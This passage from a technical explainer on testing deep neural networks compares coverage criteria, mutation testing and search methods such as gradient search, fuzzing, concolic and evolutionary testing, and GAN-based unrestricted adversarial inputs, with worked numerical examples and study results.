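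The results may also be biased in favour of diversity, because the researchers used features from VGG-16 both to measure diversity and to cluster the failures into faults. A set of pictures that is spread out by these features may reach more clusters for that reason alone. To check a related worry, they clustered all the test pictures, correct and incorrect, for two of the combinations. Sets that reached more of these general clusters did not reveal more faults, which makes the bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. A fairer test would define faults with a different set of features.

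In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated with the number of failures. The case for diversity therefore depends on counting faults rather than failures, and on the clusters approximating those faults reasonably well. The networks were also weak for their tasks. The two digit classifiers were right 84.5% and 87.9% of the time, compared with 98% or more for the ones that Pei and colleagues tested. Better networks would have fewer faults, and those might be harder to find by varying the pictures.

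Other studies have found more support for surprise coverage. Guo and colleagues report that Yan and colleagues (2024) compared test sets of equal size with different proportions of adversarial examples, and found that surprise coverage rose with the number of errors but neuron-based coverage did not. Wang and a different group of colleagues (2024) found surprise coverage a better indicator of natural errors than neuron-based criteria. Some of the disagreement with Aghababaeyan and colleagues may arise because one side counted failures and the other counted faults.

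Dola and colleagues (2023) instead measure coverage of the input space. Their method, input distribution coverage, uses a generative model to summarise each picture in a few numbers, such as the slant or thickness of a digit. The method divides the range of each number into sections and counts the combinations of sections that the tests include. This is closer to what the clown example requires, because the combination of "red" and "nose" is counted separately from "red" and "nose" alone. But the method misses any variation that the generative model has not learned.

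### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing evaluates a test set by how well it detects faults introduced on purpose. A tester makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change. If a test passes on the original and fails on a mutant, it "kills" that mutant, and the share of mutants killed is the mutation score. DeepMutation (2018) applied this to networks by altering the training data, the training program or the finished weights. DeepCrime (2021) based its changes on real mistakes developers make when training networks, such as mislabelling some of the data. Changing the weights takes little compute, but changing the data or the training program requires training a new network for each mutant.

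Suppose a mutant of the two-input classifier has weights (1, 0) instead of (1, −0.5). The correct output is "positive" whenever the first input exceeds 0.4. The input (1, 1) does not kill the mutant, because both versions correctly output "positive". For (0.2, 1), the original correctly outputs "negative", but the mutant's score is 0.2, so it outputs "positive" and the test kills it.

This test set has a perfect mutation score for the one mutant, but it contains no input on which the original classifier fails. The original still has the fault of relying on the second input, which a test point such as (0.6, 1.4) would expose. A mutation score measures whether the tests would detect certain changes to the model. It is evidence about existing faults only if they resemble the planted ones, which is hard to know.

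Mutation testing has so far produced somewhat better results than coverage. Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) compared test sets with different error rates and found that mutation scores were more sensitive to the errors than neuron coverage or surprise adequacy. However, Guo and colleagues note that existing mutations often fail to reflect how varied the features of the test inputs are.

TEASMA calibrates a test adequacy score, such as the mutation score, for each network. It calculates the score for many subsets of the training data, counts the faults that each subset reveals, and fits a curve that uses the score to predict the share of faults a test set will detect. The tester then calculates the score for the real test set and reads the prediction off the curve. In the published experiments, predictions based on mutation scores agreed closely with the measured fault detection rates.

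This avoids the assumption that 80% coverage means the same thing for every model. A developer can add tests until they are expected to reveal, say, 90% of the known kinds of fault. But the curve can only be calibrated on faults that show up in the data. If the training pictures include no castles under a clear sky, the castle classifier's errors on those pictures won't reveal that it relies on the weather. That fault would be missing from the total, so the predicted share could be high even if no test checks for it. A network that has almost memorised its training data also fails on few of the training examples, which leaves few errors for calibrating the curve.

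### Where the dispute stood in 2025

Researchers were still studying neuron coverage in 2025, but opinion had shifted against it. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, a paper from May of that year, introduces the idea by analogy with code, where running more statements makes finding a problem more likely. Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing and 19 empirical studies of its effectiveness. They conclude that structural coverage has come under serious scrutiny as an indicator of adequacy, because it correlates only weakly with robustness and fairness, and raising it does not necessarily reveal more errors. They recommend designing new criteria around what the tester wants to find rather than the parts of the network.

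One of the newest experiments in their review, by Zhou and colleagues (2025), measured how often the model violated metamorphic relations. Some coverage criteria correlated with the violation rate, but the correlations changed with the size of the test set, the relation and the data. A tester could not know in advance whether a given criterion would work for a new model.

A network's own confidence is often a better guide than coverage for choosing which pictures to label. DeepGini, for example, gives a picture the score 1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the network's confidence in category i. A picture scores 0.5 if the confidence is split evenly between two categories, and about 0.02 if the network is 99% confident in one. Weiss and colleagues (2022) found that DeepGini did better overall than coverage at putting failing inputs first, though Wang and colleagues (2024) found that distance-based surprise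 coverage did better than such measures. Ranking by confidence can also miss mistakes the network makes with high confidence. The sloth that a classifier called a race car with more than 99% confidence would have gone to the bottom of the list. A low score is also no reason to stop testing, because it predicts which inputs will fail, not how many faults remain.

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from small image classifiers. Of the 89 papers, 64 used MNIST and 50 used LeNet, a family of digit classifiers from the 1990s. There are criteria for the attention layers of language models, but Guo and colleagues describe coverage for models like the GPT series as largely unexplored. Part of the reason is that recording every neuron's output takes a lot of computing resources when a model has billions of neurons. Measures of the inputs avoid this problem because the resources they need don't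 depend on the model's size.

Until a criterion predicts faults reliably across models, testers have to check any criterion on their own model before relying on it, as TEASMA does. A low score can still be useful without that check, because it can show what to test next, such as snowy roads that no test contains or a group of neurons that never responds. A high score does not justify stopping. Statistical stopping rules estimate how often the model will fail in use, which requires a different kind of evidence.

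## How do search algorithms find inputs that make a network fail?

Search algorithms use the result of each run to choose the next input, because altering pictures at random may take a long time to produce a failure. Gradient search comes from machine learning, while coverage-guided fuzzing, concolic testing and evolutionary search come from software testing.

| Search | Starts from | Guiding signal | Stops when | Access needed |
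|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Unlabelled inputs on which several models agree | The change that most increases disagreement and activates a new neuron | Coverage reaches a target | Weights of every model |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Known inputs | Whether a random change raised coverage | Time or iterations run out | Neuron values or outputs, no gradients |
| Concolic | One or more known inputs | The unmet coverage goal that is closest to being met | The tool has met or abandoned every goal | All weights |
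| Evolutionary | Known or generated valid inputs | How close the model is to failing, and how new the input is | Generations or time run out | Outputs only |

### Gradient search

DeepXplore, the tool that introduced neuron coverage, tests several models together. Pei and colleagues start from an input x that every model puts in the same category, c. The tool picks one model j at random and a neuron n that no test has activated yet, then changes x to raise this objective:

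Σ_k≠j F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is model k's confidence in category c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The objective rises when model j loses confidence in c while the others keep theirs, and when neuron n becomes more active. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts.

Suppose three models each give "car" a confidence of 0.9, and the chosen neuron outputs 0.2. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the values used for images, the objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92. Now suppose a change to the picture lowers model j's confidence to 0.3 and the others' to 0.8 and 0.7, and raises the neuron's output to 0.6. The objective rises to 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.06 = 1.26.

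The tool calculates the gradient of the objective with respect to the input, moves the input a step in that direction, and repeats until model j disagrees with the others. It then saves the input, records which neurons it activated, and goes on to the next starting input, called a seed.

Before each step, a constraint changes the gradient so that the picture stays realistic. The lighting constraint brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount, depending on the sign of the average gradient. In one example, a self-driving network steered left correctly at a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. One occlusion constraint changes only the pixels inside a rectangle, to imitate something covering part of the lens. The other darkens several tiny squares to imitate dirt. To keep an Android app working, the tool may only add entries to its manifest,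 a file that lists the app's permissions and components.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 models in 2017, three for each of five data sets, using 2,000 seeds per model:

| Data set | Disagreements found per model |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 827 to 1,968 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Driving pictures | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| PDF files, malicious or harmless | 789 to 1,253 |
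| Android apps, malicious or harmless | 2,000 |

On average, the tool found about one disagreement per second on a laptop. All the image results in the table come from the lighting constraint, so brightening or darkening alone produced a disagreement from nearly every ImageNet seed. But the constraint limits darkness only by the range of possible pixel values, so some pictures may have become too dark to have a clear label. The table also counts disagreements, not confirmed errors, and the model that differs from the others may be the one that is right.

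DeepXplore needs models that differ enough for it to find inputs on which they disagree. It found none in 1,000 steps when the training sets of two small digit classifiers differed by one picture out of 60,000. When the sets differed by 10,000 pictures, it found a disagreement after 257 steps on average.

Inputs on which two networks disagree can sometimes help trace a fault to the training data. Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier on correct labels and another on data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. They generated inputs that the first classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the most similar training pictures. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled pictures. However, the method relied on a network trained on correct labels, and a developer who had those labels would have little need for the search.

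### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, picks one, alters it, and runs the model on the result. If the model fails, the fuzzer saves the input as a failing test. If the input raises coverage, the fuzzer adds it to the pool for further changes. It usually discards inputs that do neither. Small changes can therefore accumulate into a failure that no single change would have caused.

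*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) counts an input as new coverage if the network's internal response to it is far enough from every response already stored. It often compares responses from only the last layer or the one before it. The fuzzer picks recently added inputs more often and alters images by adding random noise.

Fuzzing can find some failures that a gradient-based search cannot target. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could return "not a number" instead of a value. Gradients are little help in finding this error because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to "not a number". None of the MNIST pictures triggered the error. The fuzzer triggered it in all ten runs, while random search never did in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

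They also compared a digit classifier with a compressed copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two agreed on all 10,000 test pictures. For 70% of the pictures it tried, the fuzzer found a version, changed by at most 0.4 under the l-infinity norm, on which the two models disagreed. Random search that tried the same number of changes found no new disagreements. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a change of that size can alter a digit's correct label, but that matters less here because a disagreement shows that compression changed the model's behaviour even if the picture has no clear label.

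*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) goes beyond random noise and alters pictures in eight ways, including blur, contrast, rotation and scaling. Repeated changes can make a picture meaningless, so DeepHunter moves or distorts each picture at most once. It can adjust pixel values repeatedly, as long as it either changes only a small share of the pixels, by any amount, or keeps every change below a limit. It also prioritizes inputs that it has rarely altered.

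### What the choice of coverage criterion changes

The fuzzer's designer has to choose a coverage criterion and a rule for picking seeds. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) tried seven criteria with three picking rules on four image data sets. They ran each of the 84 combinations for 15,000 iterations, starting from all the test images the model classified correctly. The changes to the images included fog, rain, blur and different lighting.

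The fastest criterion was latent space class dispersion, which measures how far the network's internal response to a picture is from the average response for the picture's true class. A run with this criterion took 128 minutes on average, compared with about 19 hours for neuron coverage and more than two days for k-multisection coverage.

The criteria that need more computation did not perform well enough to justify it. In the figures from Vekariya and colleagues, the criteria that count neurons did worse than class dispersion, although the paper calls the coverage reached broadly comparable. On all four data sets, fuzzing guided by class dispersion reached higher neuron coverage than fuzzing guided by neuron coverage itself, and the same was true of k-multisection and boundary coverage. On CIFAR-100, for example, k-multisection coverage reached 79.8% when class dispersion guided the fuzzing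 and 75.8% when k-multisection coverage did.

This suggests that the random changes produce many of the failures and that feedback from individual neurons adds little. The study cannot confirm this, because all 84 combinations used some form of coverage. Comparing criteria at equal iterations also favours the slow ones, since a tester could complete about 24 runs with class dispersion in the time that one k-multisection run takes.

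The rule for picking seeds mattered more. Vekariya and colleagues measured the share of starting pictures that led to at least one failure:

| Picking rule | Share of seeds that led to a failure |
|---|---|
| TensorFuzz (favours recent inputs) | 7% |
| DeepHunter (favours rarely altered inputs) | 65% |
| Equalized Sampling (limits the changes per original seed) | 78% |

TensorFuzz's rule mostly selects descendants of a few seed pictures. Equalized Sampling, which the study introduces, normally stops using a seed after about 100 changes to it or its descendants. On the house-number data set, it used only 49% of the seeds, compared with 48% for DeepHunter. One reason may be that there were 24,166 seeds. If each iteration alters one picture, 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of them.

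Using more seeds probably gives more varied failures, but it does not show that they come from different faults. Vekariya and colleagues leave grouping failures by fault to future work.

### Concolic testing

Concolic testing alternates between concrete runs on actual inputs and symbolic analysis, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for it. Sun, Wu and colleagues adapted the method for neural networks in a tool called DeepConcolic, described in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tool generates inputs to satisfy a coverage criterion, such as activating every neuron at least once.

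DeepConcolic first runs its existing tests to find the inactive neuron that came closest to activating. It then looks for a new input that activates that neuron. This is hard to solve for a whole network because each neuron can be on or off, which gives an enormous number of combinations. DeepConcolic therefore keeps every neuron in earlier layers on or off as it was. The target neuron's value then depends on the input only through multiplication and addition, so linear programming can find the smallest change to the input that activates it.

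The toy network from the survey by Huang and colleagues is small enough to solve by hand. For the input (0, 1), the second neuron of its second hidden layer computes −2, so it is off. In the first hidden layer, the first and third neurons are on and the second is off. If those states stay the same, an input (a, b) gives the target neuron the value

3(4a + b) − 5(−a + b) = 17a − 2b

The target neuron's value has to rise above zero. Under the l-infinity norm, the smallest change that achieves this raises a and lowers b by the same amount, d. The neuron's value is then 17d − 2(1 − d), which is positive when d exceeds 2/19, or about 0.105. The input (0.11, 0.89) meets this condition, giving the neuron a value of 0.09, and leaves the states in the first layer unchanged.

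DeepConcolic adds the new input to the tests if it lies close enough to a labelled example. Otherwise it tries again, and drops that goal if it exceeds a computation limit. It checks for failures only after it has generated the tests, by comparing the model's answer on each new input with its answer on the nearest labelled example.

Starting from a single picture, DeepConcolic activated 96 to 98% of the neurons in a digit classifier, depending on the norm, compared with 81 to 83% for DeepXplore. But DeepXplore finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic was allowed up to 12 hours, so the comparison does not show which would activate more neurons in the same time.

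High coverage did not produce many failures. When the search aimed for neuron coverage and measured changes by the l-infinity norm, about 14% of the tests on the digit classifier were adversarial examples, compared with 0.8% on a CIFAR-10 classifier. When it aimed for sign-sign coverage, a more demanding criterion based on pairs of neurons, the shares were 0.02% on the digit classifier and 0.36% on the CIFAR-10 classifier.

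### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms make random changes to a population of candidate inputs and select the best-scoring ones for the next round. They need a score for each candidate but no gradient, so they also work when the model is inside a simulator.

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, use such a search to find where a model begins to fail. Each candidate in their tool, DeepJanus, is a pair of similar inputs, and the aim is for the model to get one right and the other wrong. The tool describes a digit by the curves of its strokes, or a road by points along its centre line, and moves the points that control the shape instead of altering pixels directly.

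For digits, the tool scores each input by a margin, the model's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in any other. A negative margin means the model misclassifies the input. The tool multiplies the margins of the two inputs and searches for changes that reduce the product. If the margins are 0.5 and 0.15, the product is 0.075. If a further change lowers the second margin to −0.1, the pair straddles the boundary, and the tool gives it the best possible score, −1.

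That score alone could lead to many copies of the same pair. DeepJanus therefore keeps an archive of boundary pairs and also maximises

(distance to the nearest pair in the archive) − k · (distance between the two inputs)

where k is a constant. A boundary pair enters the archive if it is different enough from all the others. If it is too similar to one of them, the tool keeps whichever pair has its two inputs closer together. It also replaces some of the worst candidates with new ones, preferably made from seeds that have not yet produced a boundary pair. The search ran for 4,000 generations of 100 pairs for digits, but only 100 generations of 12 pairs for a self-driving car, where each test is a simulated drive.

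Every classifier has boundaries, even one that never makes a mistake, so the location of the boundary matters, not the fact that the search found failing inputs. For a well-trained driving network, nearly all the roads Riccio and Tonella found broke highway design guidelines, for instance with bends too tight for the speed. For a poorly trained network, they found many acceptable roads. The results were less reassuring for a digit classifier with 99.1% accuracy, because people still recognised the original digit in 69 of 90 failing images.

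*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) instead shows which kinds of input make a network fail. It builds on an algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The tester chooses features as the axes of a map, such as how bold a digit is and how broken its strokes are (its discontinuity). If both features run from 0 to 1 with ten levels each, a digit with boldness 0.37 and discontinuity 0.82 goes in cell (3, 8).

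Each cell keeps only the input with the lowest margin found so far. The tool picks a filled cell at random, alters its input, and works out which cell the result belongs to. The new input takes that cell if it is empty or holds an input with a higher margin. Because the choice of cell is random, the search doesn't keep returning to the input that fails worst. When the search's budget runs out, it stops, and the tester can see which combinations of features contain failures.

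Such a map could expose the castle classifier's fault if one axis were cloudiness, since the failing castle images would cluster at the clear end. But someone has to choose that axis, because the algorithm cannot add features. The feature also has to be measurable. Zohdinasab and colleagues compared their measurements with people's ratings and found a correlation of 0.90 for broken strokes but only 0.05 for the smoothness of digits, so a developer would learn almost nothing about smoothness from a map that used that measure as an axis.

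A search can also learn which changes to try. *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to choose among 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and colour saturation, with a reward when an image classifier gives a wrong answer. A tester could try all 125 on a sample of pictures, so learning is more useful when there are too many combinations to try.

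### Failures, diversity and cost

None of these studies tested all four kinds of search on the same model with the same budget, so we can't rank them overall. The fairest comparisons are between a directed search and a random one. In addition to the digit experiments, Odena and Goodfellow ran their fuzzer and random search for 24 hours each on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The fuzzer got the model to produce six of ten forbidden words, and random search got it to produce one. Both made it repeat words, so a directed search may not be needed for failures that are easy to find. The number of failures found is also a poor way to compare tools, as the RobOT trials showed.

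The evolutionary tools have the strongest claim to finding diverse failures, because they search for diversity directly. Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus with DLFuzz, which alters pixels by following gradients, and found that DLFuzz's failures from the same seeds were less realistic and more concentrated in one region. Zohdinasab and colleagues similarly found that existing tools missed parts of the feature map. Both comparisons use measures close to what the new tool was designed to improve, and neither includes a count of faults.

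A search's running time depends largely on how long each test takes. Pei and colleagues needed about 120 milliseconds for a prediction and a gradient on a large image classifier of the time, so running thousands of steps was practical. A simulated drive takes much longer, so a search that needs few tests is more useful there than one that calculates each test quickly.

### How different are these searches from adversarial attacks?

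A standard adversarial attack starts from one labelled input, keeps the change within a small limit, and looks for any wrong answer from one model. DeepXplore uses the same kind of gradient calculation. It would be an ordinary gradient attack if a tester removed the other models and the neuron term, and replaced the lighting constraint with a limit on the norm of the change. These additions let the tool use unlabelled inputs and make large, visible changes.

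The fuzzers differ in the changes they make to inputs. Vekariya and colleagues set no norm limit, because fog or motion blur alters the whole picture. TensorFuzz with a norm limit is much closer to an attack without access to gradients, although it can also look for numerical errors and disagreements between versions of a model.

DeepHyperion looks for failures across a range of features, whereas an attacker needs only one failure. DeepJanus keeps the two inputs in a pair close together but doesn't limit how far both can move from the original seed.

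DeepConcolic differs from an adversarial attack mostly in purpose. Its failing inputs are adversarial examples in the usual sense, and some differ from a known picture by a single pixel. But the search tries to activate inactive neurons rather than produce a wrong label. Few of the tests fail, so this would be a poor strategy for an attacker. It gives a tester higher coverage, which is of little use unless coverage helps to reveal faults.

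## How can tests go beyond small changes to known examples?

Most of the searches above begin with a labelled picture and rely on its label staying correct. An unrestricted input does not have to lie close to any known example, provided its correct output is clear. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, defined the idea formally. If R is the set of all pictures that look realistic to people, the failures that bounded perturbations can find are

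{ x ∈ R : some test picture x′ has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = O(x′) = O(x), and f(x) ≠ O(x) }

and the unrestricted failures are

{ x ∈ R : f(x) ≠ O(x) }

Testing with unrestricted inputs looks for any realistic picture that the model gets wrong, which includes the failures found with bounded perturbations. For example, someone testing a sign classifier with bounded perturbations can put a few stickers on an existing stop sign. With unrestricted inputs, the tester can also make a new stop sign in another size and font, as long as people still recognise it.

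Without the distance limit, the tester needs another source of correct labels. Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator, g, turns a label y and a list of random numbers z, called the picture's code, into a picture g(z, y). It is called conditional because it takes a label as input. The discriminator is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and the generator is trained to make this harder. If g is well trained, g(z, "7") is a picture of a 7 for almost any z, so every new picture comes with a label.

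### Searching for a code that makes the model fail

Song and colleagues kept both the generator and the classifier fixed and changed only the code. To find a picture of category s that the classifier puts in category t, they minimised

−log f_t(g(z, s)) − λ₂ · log c_s(g(z, s)) + λ₁ · (how far z has moved beyond a small distance from its random start)

Here f_t is the classifier's confidence in the wrong category, t, and c_s is a second classifier's confidence in the right one, s. The second classifier, trained along with the GAN, discourages the search from producing a picture that actually shows t. The last term keeps each search near its own random start, since otherwise they might all end at the same picture.

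Suppose λ₂ is 1 and z is still near its starting point. If f_t is 0.01 and c_s is 0.9, the total is 4.61 + 0.11 = 4.72. If the search raises f_t to 0.8 while c_s drops to 0.85, the total falls to 0.22 + 0.16 = 0.38.

Five people labelled each resulting picture, and the majority label was used. One digit classifier was proven to resist any change of up to 0.1 under the l-infinity norm on 94.2% of digits. People gave the intended label to 88.8% of the new digits that fooled it. The proof still holds, because it covers only changes of that size to known digits. People also gave the intended label to 85%, 84% and 91% of the new pictures that fooled three adversarially trained networks, which classified digits, house numbers and faces respectively.

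These percentages are the share of reported failures that were genuine, not failure rates, because every picture in the samples had already fooled the classifier. They varied by digit, from 57% for 1s to 96% for 8s for the classifier with the proof. Most of the pictures were not hard in themselves. When Song and colleagues gave the valid digits that fooled one network to five others, those networks classified between 77% and 95% of them correctly.

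### A generator that adapts to its target

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, changed the generator instead of the code. They further trained an existing GAN, rewarding the generator both for realistic pictures and for pictures that a fixed classifier got wrong. Afterwards, almost any code could produce a failure, so they didn't have to search for each one. They reported that this was 400 to 2,000 times faster than the earlier method.

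The two rewards conflict. When the researchers trained a GAN from scratch on both, the gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions, so a step that made the pictures more deceptive also made them less realistic. They therefore trained for realism first, then used the combined reward on only some steps. People gave the intended label to 80% of the failing digits made for a classifier with a robustness proof, compared with 66% of misclassified digits from the same GAN without the extra training.

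They also tried adversarial training against this generator. In each round, the generator started again from its original weights and adapted to the current classifier. The researchers then added 80,000 of its pictures to the training data and trained the classifier until it got almost all of them right. But in the next round, the generator found new kinds of failure. After 30 rounds, it could still adapt until more than 80% of its pictures fooled the classifier.

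That figure counts every picture on which the classifier disagreed with the label given to the generator, and some of those pictures may not have shown the intended digit. The problem is probably worse on ImageNet, where the adapted generator fooled a classifier more than 99% of the time after 40 training steps, but a standard automatic score of picture quality typically fell from 70 to 12.

### Changing features inside the generator

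In 2021, Dunn and colleagues changed the values that the generator's neurons pass on, without changing its weights. The castle and palace tests use this method. The researchers used BigGAN, a conditional generator for ImageNet pictures, which they divided into 18 layers.

Each test starts with a random code z and a label y, from which the generator draws a new picture, the seed. If the classifier gets the seed right, the method draws the picture again from the same code and label, but adds a small number to the output of each neuron in some of the layers. If g₁ to g_n are the layers and p_i is the list of numbers added after layer i, the altered picture is

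t(g(z, y), p) = (g′_n ∘ … ∘ g′₁)(z, y, p), where g′_i(o) = g_i(o) + p_i

The symbol ∘ means that each layer works on the output of the one before. If every p_i is zero, the result is the seed. The limit on the total change is

‖p̄‖₂ < ε

where p̄ is a single list of all the numbers added anywhere in the generator. This resembles a bounded perturbation, except that it measures the change in the generator's internal values instead of the pixels.

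A toy generator with two layers shows how a small internal change can produce a large change in pixels. Its first layer computes a cloudiness value of 2z, and its second gives each of four sky pixels a brightness of 1 minus a tenth of that value. For z = 1, the cloudiness is 2 and each pixel is 0.8. Adding 3 to the cloudiness makes it 5 and darkens each pixel to 0.5, so the l-2 size of the pixel change is 0.3 × √4 = 0.6. If the sky had 250,000 values instead of four, the same internal change would produce a pixel change of 0.3 × 500 = 150, which is 50 times the usual limit for ImageNet.

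In the real generator, neurons don't come with labels such as "cloudiness". The researchers altered only the first six layers, which control coarse features such as an object's shape, position and colour. They compared 1,000 seeds with the final pictures, and every change was far larger than the usual pixel limits under both norms.

The search follows the gradient to find p. To make the classifier call a palace a castle, it minimises

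L(p) = (highest confidence in any category except castle) − (confidence in castle) + c

and succeeds when L(p) drops below zero, which means that the classifier prefers "castle" by more than the margin c. With c = 0.1, a confidence of 0.7 in "palace" and 0.2 in "castle" gives L = 0.6. If the search changes these to 0.4 and 0.55, L is −0.05 and the search stops. A test took 0.8 minutes on average. The researchers found that they did not need to penalise large changes, because p starts at zero and grows slowly enough to be still acceptably small when the classifier fails.

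There are two reasons to be careful with the figure of about 80% for tests that keep the seed's label. In the 2020 study behind it, Dunn and colleagues left out the seeds that people rejected for not showing the intended object, an average of 53 in every 192. If a tester skips that check and both rates hold, only about 58% of the tests are labelled correctly. The study also chose its wrong labels at random, such as "goldfish" for a volcano, whereas the 2021 tests mostly concern similar categories, where a small change may turn a palace into something a person would call a castle.

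### Eight faults planted on purpose

To find out whether such tests reveal faults, Dunn and colleagues trained eight classifiers to rely on the wrong feature, as with the sky over castles and palaces. They generated 200 tests for each classifier, half starting from each of the two categories. They then compared each seed with its failing version to see whether the irrelevant feature had visibly changed in the direction expected from the fault. For example, a test that started from a palace counted as revealing the fault if the sky was noticeably cloudier when the classifier called the image a castle.

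| Planted rule | Tests revealing it, first category to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Alp if colours are vivid, volcano if dull | 94% | 88% |
| Orange if there are leaves, lemon if not | 69% | 11% |
| Wolf if on snow, husky if on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% |
| German shepherd if tongue is in, golden retriever if out | 25% | 34% |
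| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug if handle is on the right, cup if on the left | 15% | 16% |

The rates range from 9%, for pens altered until the classifier classified them as screwdrivers, to 94%, for alps altered until it classified them as volcanoes. The search is designed only to make the classifier fail, so it included no instruction to change the sky or the leaves.

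Dunn and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low rates. The classifier may have learned something other than the intended rule, such as a texture that happened to coincide with it in the few hundred training pictures, or the generator may be bad at making the change. They think the second explanation is why the rate for oranges and lemons is so lopsided. The generator can easily remove leaves from around an orange, but it rarely draws a lemon surrounded by leaves.

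The researchers labelled the pictures themselves. They acknowledge that this was partly subjective, and they published many examples so that readers could judge. It probably matters more that they knew which feature to look for. Someone who did not know about the planted rule would have to notice, among all the other changes, that 9 pens out of 100 had tilted the same way.

The lowest rates also need a comparison with classifiers that have no planted fault. Volcanoes may tend to be duller than alps in ordinary photographs, so a search against a normal classifier might also dull the colours. Dunn and colleagues tested EfficientNet-B4 on the same pairs of categories, which is the closest thing to a control, but they gave no percentages. A rate of 9% could be partly chance, though the high rates for features that have little to do with the object, like the sky, are still convincing.

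### Failures that nobody could explain

EfficientNet-B4 had no planted faults, yet the method produced at least 200 failing tests for every pair of categories. When the researchers looked at an image of a palace that the classifier had labeled a castle, they could not tell which feature had caused the error. The changes did not follow a simple rule like the one about the sky.

They argue that this should be expected. A classifier that has to tell lions from sunflowers doesn't need to learn what a leg is, since fur is a better clue and legs may be hidden. It may also rely on a feature that people have no word for, whereas the researchers chose planted features that are easy to recognise.

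A developer therefore learns much less from the method about a real classifier than about one with a planted fault. The failures show that something is wrong, and the trials on adversarially trained networks suggest that pixel tests would mostly miss it. But a developer cannot tell from the failures what to correct, or whether 200 of them come from one fault or from fifty. Some of the pairs are also poorly suited to this kind of test, because many people would struggle to say how a screen differs from a monitor, or a coffee mug from a cup.

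### Searching for pictures that confuse people too

Testers also use generators other than GANs. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) proposed searching with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a short code and a decoder turns the code back into a picture. A picture of a digit has 784 pixels, and in their later experiments its code had 400 numbers. Training arranges the codes so that points between those of two known pictures usually decode to something plausible. Averaging the codes of two digits and decoding the result gives a digit of intermediate shape, rather than one digit printed faintly over the other, as averaging their pixels would.

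Unlike the GANs above, an autoencoder also has an encoder that can turn any existing picture into a code, so a search can start from real data.

SINVAD's genetic search gives each candidate picture i, made from a seed i₀, the score

|E(i) − E(i₀)| if the classifier's answer has changed, and infinity if it has not

where E is the encoder. The search looks for the lowest score, which belongs to the picture most like the seed that the classifier puts in a different category. This picture lies just across the classifier's boundary.

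Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, had people rate such pictures. They took 100 seeds from a data set of digits and 100 from one of letters, and made three boundary pictures from each seed, one with SINVAD and two with ordinary pixel attacks. People rated from 1 to 5 how much each picture resembled each of the two categories it lay between. The confusion score was 5 minus the difference between the two ratings, so a picture rated equally similar to a 7 and a 9 got the highest score, 5, and an obvious 7 got 1.

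SINVAD's pictures were the most confusing on both data sets, though the effect was small to medium. A random SINVAD picture would score higher than a random picture from the more confusing of the two pixel attacks about 63 to 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

Dunn and colleagues would regard a confusing picture as an invalid test, but Kang and colleagues wanted confusing pictures. They reason that a search over pixels can fool a classifier with noise that people ignore, whereas a search limited to realistic pictures can fool a good classifier only with a picture that really is ambiguous. The human ratings are reasonable evidence that SINVAD's codes cover realistic pictures, which is what they were meant to show.

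A classifier cannot fail on a picture with no correct label, but such pictures can show which categories it easily confuses. The pairs of categories that SINVAD found roughly matched those that look alike to people. If a classifier easily confused two categories that look nothing alike, that could signal a problem. When Kang and colleagues deliberately mixed up some training labels, their search revealed the problem sooner than the standard test set did.

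Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, used a conditional autoencoder instead, so every picture comes with a label, as with a conditional GAN. They searched for codes that leave the classifier most uncertain, with a second goal of keeping the code near the centre of the range where training pictures lie. With a code of two numbers, the point (3, 3) is about 3,000 times less likely than (1, 1), and a decoder trained on almost nothing like it may produce an unrecognisable picture. The second goal avoids many bad pictures, but it also steers the search away from rare ones.

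### Realism against variety

Testers can adjust this trade-off directly. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a setting called truncation in StyleGAN2, a widely used type of GAN. Truncation moves every code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1, nothing changes. With ψ = 0.6, a number that was 2 above average becomes 1.2 above average, so the pictures become more typical and vary less.

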